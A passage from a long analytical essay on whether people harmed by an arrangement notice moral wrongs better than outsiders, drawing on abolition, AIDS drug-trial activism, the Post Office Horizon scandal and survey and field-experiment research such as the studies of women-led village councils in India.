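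Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, concludes that freed people's participation produced freer labour in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States than many white abolitionists' arguments would have. This depends on a guess about what would have happened otherwise, but the abolitionists' plans, which included apprenticeship, are on record. Freed people's gains were limited, however. Southern legislatures passed laws to restrict them, planters refused to sell them land, and white terrorists attacked those who tried to get ahead. Sharecropping itself trapped many families in debt. Leaders who had been enslaved did not necessarily side with freed people, either. Toussaint Louverture, a former slave who governed what became Haiti, used soldiers to keep them on the plantations.

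### Can one history support the conclusion?

Critics object that Anderson draws conclusions about all moral progress from one institution, and mainly from its end in the United States. Many countries have laws against cruelty to animals and small children, and other people campaigned for those laws, so a group can gain protection without mass resistance of its own. This is a good objection to the claim that contention by the victims is necessary, but it leaves open whether victims who can object notice wrongs better than people who speak for them.

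Enslaved people had also been objecting for a very long time. The historian Christopher Brown told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that slaves periodically attacked slavery in many civilisations, but that he knows of only one lasting and successful moral campaign against it, which began in eighteenth-century Britain. If he is right, the people harmed often objected but rarely received sustained attention. Brown told Asterisk, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, that the American Revolution and its aftermath created a political and moral climate in which a campaign against the slave trade could form. This explanation of the timing has little to do with new information from slaves.

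Other historians emphasise economics, religion or war. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up slavery as the West Indian colonies became less valuable to it. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave trade was still profitable when Parliament banned it in 1807. Quakers and evangelicals supplied much of the campaign's organisation, and slavery in the United States ended through a war that began over secession. These explanations can be compatible with Anderson's. Enslaved people who fled to the Union army weakened the Confederacy, and a large revolt in Jamaica began in December 1831, less than two years before the British abolition act. It is hard to say how much each cause contributed.

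This uncertainty about what ended slavery matters less for the question of who noticed that it was wrong. Enslaved people plainly noticed early, which is not very surprising, since almost anyone would object to being a slave. But a person can reject slavery for himself without rejecting it for others. Jamaica's Maroons, communities of people who had escaped slavery and their descendants, won their freedom in treaties of 1739 and agreed in return to hand over future runaways. Their resistance showed that slavery was terrible for slaves, but it was not by itself a judgment that nobody should be a slave.

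Agnes Tam raises a more basic objection. She thinks most Britons already knew slavery was wrong before the campaign against the slave trade began in 1787. In Parliament, defenders of the trade mostly avoided questions of justice and talked about the national economy. If most people didn't need convincing, biased moral reasoning can't have been the main obstacle to abolition.

Tam thinks the obstacle was a social norm. She uses the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's account, on which members of a group are jointly committed to a way of acting and feel they owe it to each other to conform. In her example of foot-binding in China, many parents knew that binding their daughters' feet was cruel but did it anyway, even at times when it was illegal. Privately persuading such parents that it is wrong changes nothing, because they already think so. The group has to revise its commitment together.

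Tam argues that the abolitionists succeeded by appealing to British honour. They gave people reasons, as Britons, to be ashamed of the slave trade, and did not need to teach them a new moral truth. She adds that the movement was not the equal contest between powerful and powerless that Anderson's theory calls for, since most of its founders, petitioners and sugar boycotters were white Britons. Black abolitionists such as Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano took part but were a small minority.

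Anderson cites the slave-ship captain John Newton, who had no scruples about the trade until, on her account, abolitionists challenged it. Tam replies that Newton may have changed his mind privately before the movement began, and that he published his regrets only in 1788. Because the date he changed his mind is contested, his case does not settle much.

If Tam is right, people can recognise a wrong and still do nothing, and better detection will not help. But her argument needs stronger evidence that the public already knew. People could dislike slavery in general without knowing what happened on the ships, which the campaigners spent years publicising. One of her own examples also supports Anderson. In 1787, when the abolition committee was campaigning only against the slave trade, partly for tactical reasons, Cugoano published a book demanding an end to slavery itself. Parliament did not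 pass a law to end slavery until 1833.

### AIDS patients and drug trials

It is hard to isolate what the objectors contributed to the abolition of slavery, which took a long time and had many causes. This is easier with AIDS activism in the United States, because activists and researchers argued over specific rules. In a 1986 trial, researchers gave the drug AZT to 145 patients and a placebo to 137. Nineteen patients on the placebo and one on AZT died, and the researchers stopped the trial early. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the drug in March 1987, the same month that activists in New York founded ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power.

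Patients with fatal illnesses objected to how researchers ran drug trials. They thought it wrong to give dying people placebos, to bar participants from taking other medicines that might keep them alive, and to exclude many of the people who would eventually need the drug. Some participants also broke the rules by sharing their pills or having chemists test the capsules to find out who was getting the real drug. Researchers who relied on official records could therefore believe they were comparing two separate groups when they were not. The patients knew this because they had broken the rules themselves, but the scientists had no easy way to detect it.

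The sociologist Steven Epstein followed disputes over AIDS research in his book *Impure Science* (1996). In an earlier article, "The Construction of Lay Expertise" (1995), he described how activists gained credibility with researchers. They learned the language of the science and established themselves as representatives of people with AIDS. They combined ethical and scientific claims, arguing that a trial people found intolerable would also produce bad data. They also took sides in existing scientific disputes, such as whether trial participants should resemble ordinary patients.

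The activists had considerable success. In 1989 federal officials began letting some patients who could not join a trial receive experimental drugs while the trial was still running. By the mid-1990s activists were full voting members of the committees at the National Institutes of Health that oversaw the development of AIDS drugs, and they had representatives at FDA meetings on drug approval.

Epstein attributes much of this to advantages that most harmed groups lack. The epidemic hit gay communities that already had organisations, money and some political influence. White middle-class men dominated these communities, and many members were doctors, scientists or teachers. Activists who campaigned on behalf of women with AIDS made slower progress. The official US definition of AIDS did not include invasive cervical cancer until 1993, although activists had complained for years that it overlooked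 illnesses specific to women.

Activists were better at identifying problems with trials than at judging drugs. Martin Delaney, who led a campaign in San Francisco, had once taken an experimental hepatitis drug that cured him but damaged the nerves in his feet. According to Times Higher Education's *The guinea pigs who fashioned their trials* (1997), he thought this was a fair deal and wanted patients, not doctors, to decide which risks were worth taking. Patients know which risks they would accept, but that doesn't tell them whether a drug works. By 1994 one group of activists was asking the FDA to require a large trial before it approved the new drug saquinavir, because faster approval had left patients with little idea of what their medicines did. This request infuriated other activists. *AIDS and Objectivity*, a review of Epstein's book in Issues in Science and Technology, criticises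 him for neglecting how the activists' own perceptions were coloured.

### The Post Office and its computer records

Unlike activists who could publish data and occupy buildings, sub-postmasters in Britain mostly faced their accuser, the Post Office, alone. Sub-postmasters run local post offices as independent businesses, and under their contracts the Post Office often expected them to cover any missing money. In 1999 the Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu. Errors in Horizon made money appear to be missing from branches.

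Sub-postmasters complained about Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, almost from the start. Alan Bates, who ran a branch in Llandudno in Wales, refused to pay for shortfalls he could not explain, and the Post Office ended his contract in 2003. The magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven sub-postmasters in 2009, and Bates and others formed a campaign group the same year. In December 2019 the High Court ruled, in a case brought by 555 claimants, that Horizon had contained errors that could cause false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. Lloyd's Press Association report *Post Office scandal* put the number of people wrongly prosecuted at around 1,000.

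A public inquiry led by a retired judge, Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its findings in July 2025. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) describes the human effects as "disastrous". Some people had to repay small sums, others went to prison, and some died before they received compensation. Williams also concluded that Post Office bosses should have known that Horizon was faulty but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" (Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*). The Post Office's chair, Nigel Railton, responded in *We apologise unreservedly*, admitting that the Post Office "did not listen to postmasters".

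The inquiry has not yet published its full account of who knew what, and when. Williams (2026) wrote in July, in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, that five more chronological volumes were still some months from completion.

An honest sub-postmaster had one important advantage over the Post Office, which was that she knew she had not taken the money. She usually couldn't say what had gone wrong, because she couldn't examine the software. She also couldn't easily tell whether anyone else had the same trouble, and many sub-postmasters later testified that the helpline had told them they were the only ones. The Post Office had everyone's complaints and could have compared them, as the women in Carmita Wood's circle compared their experiences, but it treated each shortfall as a separate case of theft or carelessness.

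A single denial would have been weak evidence, because thieves also deny stealing, but hundreds of denials from people with clean records, all using the same new system, were much stronger evidence. The denials were harder to act on in court because English law presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence.

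Many sub-postmasters did not object openly. Some paid the shortfalls out of savings or borrowed from relatives, and some signed off accounts they knew were wrong because they were afraid of losing the branch. Counting lawsuits would therefore have underestimated the problem. The compensation schemes had paid about £1,731 million to over 14,000 claimants by 30 September 2026, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. That is more than 25 times the number who went to court in the group case, although many of these later claims concerned smaller losses.

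### Women who opposed votes for women

The people affected by an arrangement may also organise to defend it. In 1889 the novelist Mary Ward and 103 other women signed "An Appeal Against Female Suffrage" in the British magazine *The Nineteenth Century*. Women in the United States formed anti-suffrage associations, which combined in 1911 as the National Association Opposed to Woman Suffrage under Josephine Dodge, a founder of day nurseries for working mothers.

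Many women who opposed women's suffrage argued that women had a distinct kind of public influence, through charities, schools and local boards, and that they would lose it if they became one more set of party voters. The American leaders of this opposition were mostly wealthy and well connected, so they may have had influence that a factory worker lacked, though suffragists also had plenty of rich leaders. Some women may have adapted their wishes to what they could get, but this is a weak explanation for those who ran national campaigns.

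In November 1895 Massachusetts held an advisory referendum on whether women should be able to vote in town and city elections. Women who were eligible to vote for school committees could take part. Official returns give the following result:

| | Yes | No | Share voting yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 86,970 | 186,976 | 32% |
| Women | 22,204 | 861 | 96% |

About 23,000 women voted, roughly one in 25 of those who could have registered. For years, opponents of suffrage cited the low turnout as proof that women did not want the vote, while suffragists pointed out that 96% of the women who voted supported it.

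Both readings are doubtful. A woman who opposed women's suffrage might have thought it inconsistent to vote, so the "no" total probably understates the opposition. Others may not have known about the referendum, had husbands who disapproved, or seen little point in a nonbinding vote. Many were probably indifferent. That 24 in 25 women did not vote is therefore weak evidence that they accepted the arrangement, and even weaker evidence that it was just.

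Most women in Massachusetts did not use this chance to object to their exclusion from the vote, but the women's movement had been objecting for decades. If the exclusion was wrong, the detection rate depends on whether one counts individual women or movements. Counting movements makes detection look easy, because a group of several hundred thousand people will contain some who object to almost anything, including arrangements that do not harm the group.

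The women who campaigned against suffrage were also affected by it, and they thought it would harm women. If they were wrong, their campaign was a false alarm from members of the same group that raised the true one. An official in 1895 who trusted women's judgment about women's interests would still have had to decide which women to trust.

### Complaints that history forgets

Slavery, AIDS trials and Horizon are famous partly because the objectors turned out to be right. Writers looking for examples of moral error tend to choose cases that everyone now agrees were wrong, and then find that the victims had complained. They have less reason to write about people who complained of an injustice that did not exist.

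Suppose, with invented numbers, that people made 200 serious complaints in some period and 60 were justified. Historians later write about 20 of the justified ones and one unjustified complaint. Their readers would conclude that 20 of 21 complaints, or 95%, were justified, when the true figure was 30%. Adding more famous cases would not correct the error, because historians would have selected them in the same way.

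Some mistaken complaints do survive in the record. Many working-class parents in Victorian England felt that compulsory smallpox vaccination wronged them, and in 1885 tens of thousands of people demonstrated against it in Leicester. Their grievance about repeated fines, which fell hardest on the poor, was reasonable, but many also wrongly believed that vaccination did not protect their children from smallpox. Southern slaveholders also sincerely complained of northern oppression. These examples show that false alarms happen, but not how often.

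Famous cases don't show what share of wrongs the people harmed detect either, because wrongs that nobody objected to are unlikely to be on anyone's list. Justified complaints can also disappear. Some post office branches used an earlier accounting program, Capture, between 1992 and 2000. The consultancy Kroll reported that Capture was probably faulty too, but only in 2024, after the Horizon campaign had made such complaints believable. If Horizon had worked, people would probably still assume that the sub-postmasters who used Capture had lost or stolen the missing money. The government has since announced an investigation into other software that branches used before Horizon.

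Selection affects some conclusions more than others. One well-documented case is enough to show that affected people can notice a wrong that an institution with better records misses, and cases like Horizon also show how this happens. Estimating how often it happens requires a record of every complaint, compiled before anyone knows which are justified, and an independent way to check them.

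## Experiments and surveys on who notices unfair treatment

Researchers who run experiments and surveys choose whom to question before they know the answers, so they avoid the selection bias that makes famous historical cases misleading. They can also ask affected people and outsiders the same questions. Most, though, have measured only something related to noticing a wrong, such as predicting a partner's opinions or believing that racism is common.

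### Imagining someone's view and asking for it

Habermas complained that a theorist can imagine other people's positions without talking to them. Psychologists have tested an everyday version of this called perspective taking, which means imagining oneself in another person's situation. Eyal, Steffel and Epley, in *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), reported 25 experiments on whether it helps people understand someone else. They described eight of the tests to 336 online workers, and about 68% predicted that perspective taking would help.

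In the first 15 experiments, participants judged strangers, for example by naming the emotion in a photographed face, picking out the fake smiles in short videos, or guessing who was lying. Some were told to adopt the other person's perspective. They said they tried harder to see things from the other side, but they were slightly less accurate than participants without those instructions. In nine more experiments, people mostly predicted the tastes and opinions of partners or strangers, and the instructions did not reliably help them either. Over the whole series, the instructions lowered accuracy by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a small effect that was statistically significant in only a few individual experiments.

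In the last experiment, Eyal and colleagues recruited 104 couples, who had been together for ten years on average, and added a group who could ask their partners questions. One partner predicted how strongly the other would agree with 20 statements, on a seven-point scale. Before predicting, some wrote for five minutes about a day in their partner's life from the partner's point of view, and others spent five minutes asking the partner about all or half of the statements.

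| What the predictor did beforehand | Average number exactly right, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Used any strategy they liked | 4.9 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 4.0 |
| Asked about half the statements (two groups) | 7.4 and 6.4 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.6 |

Random guessing would get about 2.9 right. People who asked about half the statements improved only on the half they had discussed. Eyal and colleagues expected this because they used statements whose answers don't predict one another. But someone who knows what a group has objected to in the past faces much the same problem when guessing its view of something unrelated.

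The predictors also thought, on average, that they had about 14 answers right when they had about 6. Those who had asked were not much more confident than the others, so an official who imagines what tenants think may feel about as sure as one who has talked to them.

The partner's own answer decided what was correct in this experiment, so asking the partner was almost certain to be the most accurate method. The last experiment also had only about 20 couples in each group. And the task already required the people without instructions to think about their partners. Eyal and colleagues suggest that perspective taking might still help a politician who would otherwise forget to consider what he knows about citizens' views. Their results support a narrower conclusion, that someone who wants to know whether people object to an arrangement will learn more by asking them than by thinking harder about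 them. Researchers have since given language models a similar task, with social groups in place of spouses.

### How disabled people and outsiders rate life with a disability

People can badly misjudge lives very unlike their own. *The disability paradox* (Albrecht and Devlieger, 1999) drew on interviews with 153 disabled people. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% said their quality of life was good or excellent, although most outsiders would have thought their daily lives undesirable.

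The gap can be wide even for people who work with patients. Gill (1999), in *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'*, reports that 86% of people paralysed by high spinal injuries rated their quality of life as average or better. Only 17% of emergency doctors, nurses and technicians expected to say the same after such an injury. Gill compiled these figures with Not Dead Yet, which campaigns against assisted suicide and so had a reason to pick striking ones, but researchers with no such cause have found similar gaps.

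Jason Riis and colleagues (2005) gave handheld computers to 49 kidney patients on dialysis and 49 healthy people, and prompted them at random moments for a week to record their mood, rather than asking for overall impressions of their lives. The patients' moods were about as good as those of the healthy people. The healthy people had expected that being on dialysis would make them much unhappier. The patients also expected good health to bring better moods than the healthy people reported.

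Koch (2000), in *The illusion of paradox*, replied to Albrecht and Devlieger that there was no real paradox. The paradox disappears if disabled people describe their lives accurately and outsiders guess badly. Another explanation is that disabled people have adapted.

Some evidence suggests that people adapt to their condition. Dylan Smith and colleagues (2006) studied people with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body, and people who had had one reversed. Despite their first-hand experience, the former patients rated life with a colostomy lower than current patients did, and about as low as the general public did. The current patients may have adapted, or the former patients may have forgotten how well they had coped.

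People don't seem to adapt to disability completely, however. Richard Lucas (2007) used annual German and British surveys of the same people and found that life satisfaction dropped when people became disabled and mostly stayed down. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee (2008) also used the British survey and found a partial recovery. Disability probably makes many people less satisfied, but by less than outsiders expect.

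Only some kinds of adaptation are worrying. Someone who learns new skills and finds new interests after an injury has a better life as a result, but someone who stops expecting other people to treat her fairly has stopped noticing a wrong. Both might rate their lives eight out of ten, so an official can't use ratings of overall quality of life to tell the two kinds of adaptation apart.

The rating also doesn't separate a condition from the arrangements around it. The wheelchair user in Toole's example could call her life excellent and still object to the kerb. Outsiders who pity her may see a misfortune she doesn't feel and overlook the kerb that annoys her every day. Pity can also lead to unfair treatment, for example if emergency staff try less hard to save an injured patient because they think his life won't be worth living. In that case, he and others with his injury are most likely to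 see the staff's mistake.

### Knowledge of history and perceptions of racism

Black Americans report more racism than White Americans do. In *The Marley hypothesis* (2013), Jessica Nelson, Glenn Adams and Phia Salter proposed that White Americans see less of it partly because they know less about the history of racism. They questioned White students at a Midwestern university and Black students at two historically Black universities.

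The students judged whether statements about the past were true. Some described real events, such as the FBI's use of hidden microphones in motels to discredit Black civil rights leaders, and others described invented events. The researchers used signal detection analysis, which compares how often students accepted the real events with how often they accepted the invented ones, to separate knowledge from a general readiness to believe such reports.

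Black students were better at telling fact from fiction and perceived more racism, both in present-day incidents and in society at large. The difference in knowledge statistically explained part of the gap in perceptions. Motive also seems to have played a role. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Claims of “Post-Racial” Society and Other Denials of Racism May Reflect Ignorance*, racial identity was linked to perceptions of racism in opposite directions among Black and White students.

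Later studies disagree about the gap in knowledge. Courtney Bonam and colleagues, in *Ignoring history, denying racism* (2019), compared Black and White students at one racially diverse university, which removes the objection that the original groups had attended very different institutions. White students again knew less about past racism, which helped to explain why they denied systemic racism more. In a second study, White participants who were taught about the history of racism in housing became more willing to acknowledge systemic racism.

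Jason Strickhouser and colleagues repeated the original study twice in a different region and reported the results in *Ignorance of History and Perceptions of Racism* (2019). The difference in knowledge between Black and White participants was far smaller than in the earlier work and not statistically significant, so it could not explain why the two groups perceived different amounts of racism.

Schools in different regions may teach different history, and the White participants may have differed in their politics. Ethan Zell, who worked on the failed replications, examined the role of politics in *Ignorance of History and Political Differences in Perception of Racism* (2022). In two preregistered studies, 463 White Americans judged 16 statements about Black history. Republicans knew less than Democrats and perceived less racism. The link between knowing the history and perceiving racism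 therefore seems better supported than the claim that Black Americans generally know the history better.

This fits Dror's view that outsiders can catch up by learning. But although historians can check whether the statements about the FBI are true, nobody has a similar way to check how racist American society is now. A person might learn accurate history and still overestimate present-day racism, or guess the level correctly without learning any.

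Jennifer Richeson and Nicole Shelton (2005) came closer to testing whether people can detect bias in front of them. Black and White students watched silent 20-second clips of White people in conversation, some of them with a Black partner. The Black students were better than the White students at identifying the people who had shown more racial bias on a reaction-time test. The result is only suggestive, because the experiment was small and psychologists dispute how well such tests measure prejudice.

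### Discrimination against the group and against oneself

Affected people see themselves as victims less often than one would expect if they were simply oversensitive. Faye Crosby interviewed about 400 residents of Newton, a suburb of Boston, for a study of working women. The employed women earned less than men in comparable jobs and thought employers treated women unfairly in general. Yet they were about as content as the men with their own jobs and pay. Crosby called this "the denial of personal discrimination" in a 1984 article.

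Donald Taylor and colleagues (1990) found a similar pattern when they asked Haitian and South Asian immigrant women in Montreal how much discrimination they faced personally and how much their group faced. Both groups of women rated the discrimination against their group higher. Other researchers have since repeated this finding with many groups, and it is one of the more dependable results in the field.

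People can report more discrimination against their group than against themselves without being in denial. Suppose a firm employs 100 women and unfairly passes over 20 of them for promotion. All 100 can truthfully say that the firm discriminates against women, and 80 can truthfully say that it has not discriminated against them personally. People may also exaggerate what happens to their group because they hear about the worst cases on the news. Fathali Moghaddam and colleagues (1997) found that people rate many kinds of events, including pleasant ones, as affecting their group more than themselves.

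Crosby's case is harder to dismiss because she had the salaries. The Newton women were underpaid as a group, but most apparently did not notice that they were underpaid themselves. Each had only her own pay to go on, and a single salary can be low for many ordinary reasons. Crosby and colleagues tested this explanation in 1986 by giving men information about the pay of male and female staff in an imaginary company. The men saw less discrimination when they compared one pair of employees at a time than when they saw the totals for the whole company.

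Lilly Ledbetter and the sub-postmasters were in the position of someone who sees one pair at a time. But the women of Newton did notice an injustice to women in general, so as a group they would have reported it even though few had a complaint of their own.

Some people notice unfair treatment but keep quiet about it. Cheryl Kaiser and Carol Miller (2001) had students read about a Black student who failed a test and blamed either discrimination or his own answers. The readers saw him as more of a complainer when he blamed discrimination, even when they knew that the person marking the test was very likely prejudiced. People who expect this reaction have a reason to blame themselves in public.

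People can also perceive mistreatment that isn't there. Robert Kleck and Angelo Strenta (1980) used make-up to give some participants what looked like a facial scar, let them see it in a mirror, and secretly removed it before they talked to a stranger. Many reported that the stranger had reacted to the scar, which shows that expecting a slight can be enough to make an ambiguous glance look like one. The participants had worn the scar for only a few minutes, so the experiment is weak evidence about people who have lived with one for years and learned how strangers usually behave.

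### Do disadvantaged people defend the system?

If disadvantaged people tended to defend the arrangements that harm them, that would threaten detection more seriously. According to system justification theory, developed by the psychologist John Jost and others, people want to believe that their society is fair. Privileged people can believe this comfortably, but for disadvantaged people it conflicts with the desire to think well of themselves and their group. In the theory's strongest version, they resolve the conflict by defending the system even more firmly than privileged people do.

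Jost, Pelham and colleagues (2001) supported this with four national surveys in the United States. Poor respondents and African Americans were more likely than others to accept limits on the right to criticise the government, and to think that economic inequality is legitimate and necessary. The researchers concluded that the people who suffer most from an arrangement are the least likely to question it. If that were generally true, officials would learn more about an arrangement's wrongs from almost anyone other than the people it harms most.

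Larger studies have mostly found the opposite. Brandt (2013), in *Do the disadvantaged legitimize the social system?*, analysed two long-running American surveys and the World Values Survey, with 151,794 respondents in total. In most of his analyses, people of lower status saw the system as less legitimate than people of higher status did, or the difference was practically zero. FORRT, a group that promotes open research, lists his result in its online atlas of replications as a failed replication of the original claim.

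Brandt then tested whether the effect appears under particular conditions. From 2015 on, he and dozens of collaborators surveyed 12,788 people, most of them university students, in 30 countries. Participants placed themselves on a ten-rung ladder from the worst off to the best off, then answered questions such as whether society is fair and how far they trust the government, the courts and the banks. *Subjective status and perceived legitimacy across countries* (Brandt, Kuppens and colleagues, 2020) reports that people on the top rung rated the system about 15 percentage points more legitimate than people on the bottom rung. Brandt and colleagues also checked whether people lower on the ladder rated the system more legitimate at any level of eight other factors, including inequality, civil liberties and self-esteem, and never found that pattern.

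Students tend to place themselves above the middle of the ladder, so this study included few very poor people. But *A cross-cultural test of competing hypotheses about system justification* (Valdes, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found a result in the same direction among 24,009 people in 42 countries. *Re-Examining Buchel et al.’s (2021) Test of the Status Legitimacy Hypothesis* (Owuamalam, Caricati and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed a 28-nation survey of 48,802 people that had seemed to support the theory. It often found that people of lower status defended the system less, even in very unequal countries, although inequality sometimes narrowed the gap.

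The theory still has some support. In a survey of 6,162 New Zealanders, Asian and Pacific Islander respondents thought relations between ethnic groups were fairer than Europeans did. But they did not think better of the political system as a whole, and Māori supported it least. In *Moderators of intergroup evaluation in disadvantaged groups*, which uses data from 715,721 online volunteers in 14 nations, members of disadvantaged groups tended to favour the advantaged group on reaction-time tests. But someone may associate rich people with good things on such a test and still think the rich pay too little tax.

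The surveys therefore weaken the fear that oppression usually keeps people from objecting, but they don't remove it. Disadvantaged people are more critical on average, yet many still call the system fair. In the 30-country study, those who believed in social mobility were more likely to call it fair. Some of them may be right about their own country, and others may tolerate the system because they expect to rise.

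The survey answers also reflect more than injustice. Valdes and colleagues found that people on both the left and the right defended the system more when the party they favoured was in power, and that satisfaction with one's own life partly explained the link between status and defending the system. Jennifer Zimmerman and Christine Reyna's three studies in *The Meaning and Role of Ideology in System Justification and Resistance* (2013) tested noticing more directly. Low-status Americans endorsed ideals about how their society should work, but were more likely than high-status Americans to recognise that it falls short of them.

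### Real symptoms and the wrong cause

People who are right that something hurts may be wrong about the cause. Some people get headaches, fatigue or burning skin near mobile phones, masts or power lines, and they blame electromagnetic fields. Researchers can test this claim more cleanly than almost any complaint about injustice, because they can switch a transmitter on and off without telling the participants or the staff who deal with them.

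James Rubin and colleagues (2006) tested 60 people who said that mobile phone signals gave them headaches and 60 people who did not. Each sat through 50-minute sessions with a phone signal, with a steady signal of similar strength, and with no signal. The sensitive participants' headaches got worse during the sessions, but by about the same amount in each. Of these participants, 60% thought a signal was present when the phone signal was on and 63% thought so when there was no signal, so their belief did not indicate whether the transmitter was on.

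Rubin and colleagues found similar results in a 2005 review of 31 blinded experiments with 725 sensitive participants. Of these experiments, 24 gave no support to the claim. The results of the other seven either did not hold up when researchers repeated the experiments, looked like statistical accidents or contradicted each other. An update in 2010 added 15 more experiments and reached the same conclusion. These tests involve fairly short exposures, so they don't rule out slow effects, but many participants had said they react within minutes.

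Expectation seems to produce at least some of the symptoms people attribute to wifi. Witthöft and Rubin (2013) showed some volunteers a television report about the dangers of wifi and then exposed everyone to a fake wifi signal. More than half of the volunteers reported symptoms, and those who had watched the report and were already anxious tended to react more strongly.

Dror's exception holds up well here, since these people know better than anyone that they are in pain. But their confidence about the cause is no reason to skip the blinded test. Removing a mast might make its neighbours feel better, but so might telling them it had been switched off. The complaints were still useful, because they gave doctors good reason to treat the symptoms and look for other causes.

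The Post Office made the opposite mistake when it blamed sub-postmasters without fairly testing Horizon. Its managers could have checked the software's figures against cash and paper records from the same branches. Testing only wifi complaints would lead a researcher to conclude that affected people misdiagnose their troubles, and testing only Horizon complaints would lead to the opposite conclusion.

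### Deciding what counts as a correct answer

The researchers in each of these studies could check participants' answers against something, but nobody has an equivalent for whether an arrangement is morally wrong. Rubin knew when the transmitter was on, Eyal and colleagues had the partners' own opinions, and Nelson and colleagues had the historical record.

Researchers can partly test this by building an unfair arrangement themselves. Mario Molina, Mauricio Bucca and Michael Macy (2019) had online volunteers play a card game in which the rules could favour one player by moving cards between players. Winners were more likely than losers to call the game fair, even when the rules heavily favoured them. This supports the view that people who benefit from an arrangement tend to miss what is wrong with it.

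The losers were not clearly better judges, though. As the rules moved more cards, both winners and losers became less likely to call the results fair, but the change was larger among winners. Losers seem to have been readier to object under any rules. That would give them a higher hit rate than winners but probably also a higher false-alarm rate, and the modest claim about affected people has to rule out that combination. The experiment also leaves out most of what standpoint theorists think gives affected people an advantage, because players risk little in a card game, have no long history together and cannot compare experiences.

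The game also has an agreed standard, since nearly everyone thinks a card game should not favour one player. This makes the results easy to mark, but it leaves out real moral errors, the cases that matter most here, in which most of the people an experimenter could ask for the right answer will get it wrong.

The available substitutes all have this problem. Affected people can't mark their own answers, a panel of experts might share the assumptions that an objection challenges, and people may be objecting to the law itself. Researchers could use past errors that nearly everyone now recognises, such as slavery, but their participants would already know the answers. And if a psychologist in 1900 had asked respected citizens to mark which complaints were justified, the citizens would probably have marked a housewife's complaint that she worked without pay as a false alarm.

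## Natural experiments and complaint records

Psychologists can't easily check whether people's judgments about real injustice are correct, but governments sometimes create a better test by accident. A government may give a group a new way to influence decisions in some places but not others, so researchers can see what changed. It may also record thousands of complaints before anyone knows which are justified, and researchers can then compare them with records that the complainants did not write.

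### Village councils reserved for women

In 1993 an amendment to India's constitution required the states to give elected village councils more control over public spending and to reserve a third of the chiefs' positions for women. Each council covers about 10,000 people in several villages and decides on matters such as wells, roads and irrigation. Officials listed the councils in a district by an old serial number and reserved every third one, so in effect chance decided which councils had to have a woman as chief. Chattopadhyay and Duflo (2004), in *Women as Policy Makers*, surveyed 161 councils in Birbhum, a district of West Bengal, and later 100 hamlets in Udaipur, a poorer and much drier district of Rajasthan.

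They first had to find out what women and men wanted. People may give socially acceptable answers to a survey, so the researchers counted the formal requests and complaints that villagers had brought to the council in the previous six months. Villagers had to go to the council office to complain, which suggests that they cared about the matter. For each type of investment, the researchers subtracted its share of men's requests from its share of women's.

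This measure could mislead if women found it harder to complain and spoke up only about their most pressing problems. In Birbhum, women had brought a complaint in 11% of villages with an ordinary council and 20% of those with a reserved one, but the mix of topics was about the same in both. The women who spoke up only under a woman chief seem to have wanted much the same things as those who would have complained anyway.

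| | Share of women's requests for public works | Share of men's | Result in reserved councils | Result in other councils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Bengal, drinking water | 31% | 17% | 23.8 sources built or repaired per village | 14.7 |
| West Bengal, roads | 31% | 25% | 41% of villages had good roads | 23% |
| Rajasthan, drinking water | 54% | 43% | 7.3 sources built or repaired per hamlet | 4.7 |
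| Rajasthan, roads | 13% | 23% | 90% of hamlets had good roads | 98% |

Women collect the drinking water in both districts. In West Bengal they also do most of the paid work on the roads, whereas in Rajasthan men travel long distances to look for jobs and have more use for a good road. Assuming from West Bengal that women want roads would therefore have been a mistake in Rajasthan. Under women chiefs, spending moved towards women's requests in both places, but not always away from men's. In West Bengal, councils reserved for women chiefs built about as much irrigation as the others, although men asked for it far more often than women did.

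Random assignment rules out the most obvious alternative explanation, that villages willing to elect a woman already cared more about wells. But the women chiefs were also poorer and less educated than the men, few had held office before, and 43% said their husbands helped them with the job. To separate the effects of these differences from the effect of sex, Chattopadhyay and Duflo made two further comparisons. They found nearly the same result when they compared the women with chiefs who were also new because the reservation rules had barred their predecessors, and when they looked only at councils reserved for disadvantaged castes and tribes, where male and female chiefs were about equally poor.

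Electoral pressure is harder to rule out as an explanation. Women seldom won re-election once their seats were no longer reserved, so they had less reason than men to please voters. When Chattopadhyay and Duflo compared them with chiefs whose seats were due to become reserved at the next election, the difference in spending remained. That suggests the women were following their own priorities, although some of the other chiefs may not have known this would happen to their seats.

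Women chiefs built no more wells in the villages where women had complained about water than the general pattern in the district predicted, as they would have if they had simply been better listeners. Chattopadhyay and Duflo conclude that these chiefs served other women well because they wanted the same things. This supports Jane Mansbridge's argument for representatives who share their constituents' experience. Women's complaints described their priorities accurately but influenced spending less than the chief's own priorities did.

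Later studies qualify the result. Radu Ban and Vijayendra Rao (2008) found that women chiefs in southern India did little more than male chiefs to provide what women wanted. Pranab Bardhan and colleagues (2010) returned to West Bengal and found that reserving the post for a woman did not improve the targeting of welfare benefits and worsened it for low-caste households. Reservation may help the average woman in a village while leaving out the poorest, which would be consistent with the argument about elite capture. Ramya Parthasarathy and colleagues (2019) analysed transcripts of village assemblies in Tamil Nadu and found that officials were less likely to give a relevant answer to women than to men, but that women presidents responded to women more.

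The requests are also limited as evidence of wrongs. A woman who asks for a nearer well is not objecting to the custom that makes fetching water her job, perhaps because she accepts it or because she thinks the council can improve wells but can't change what husbands do.

### Famine and the press

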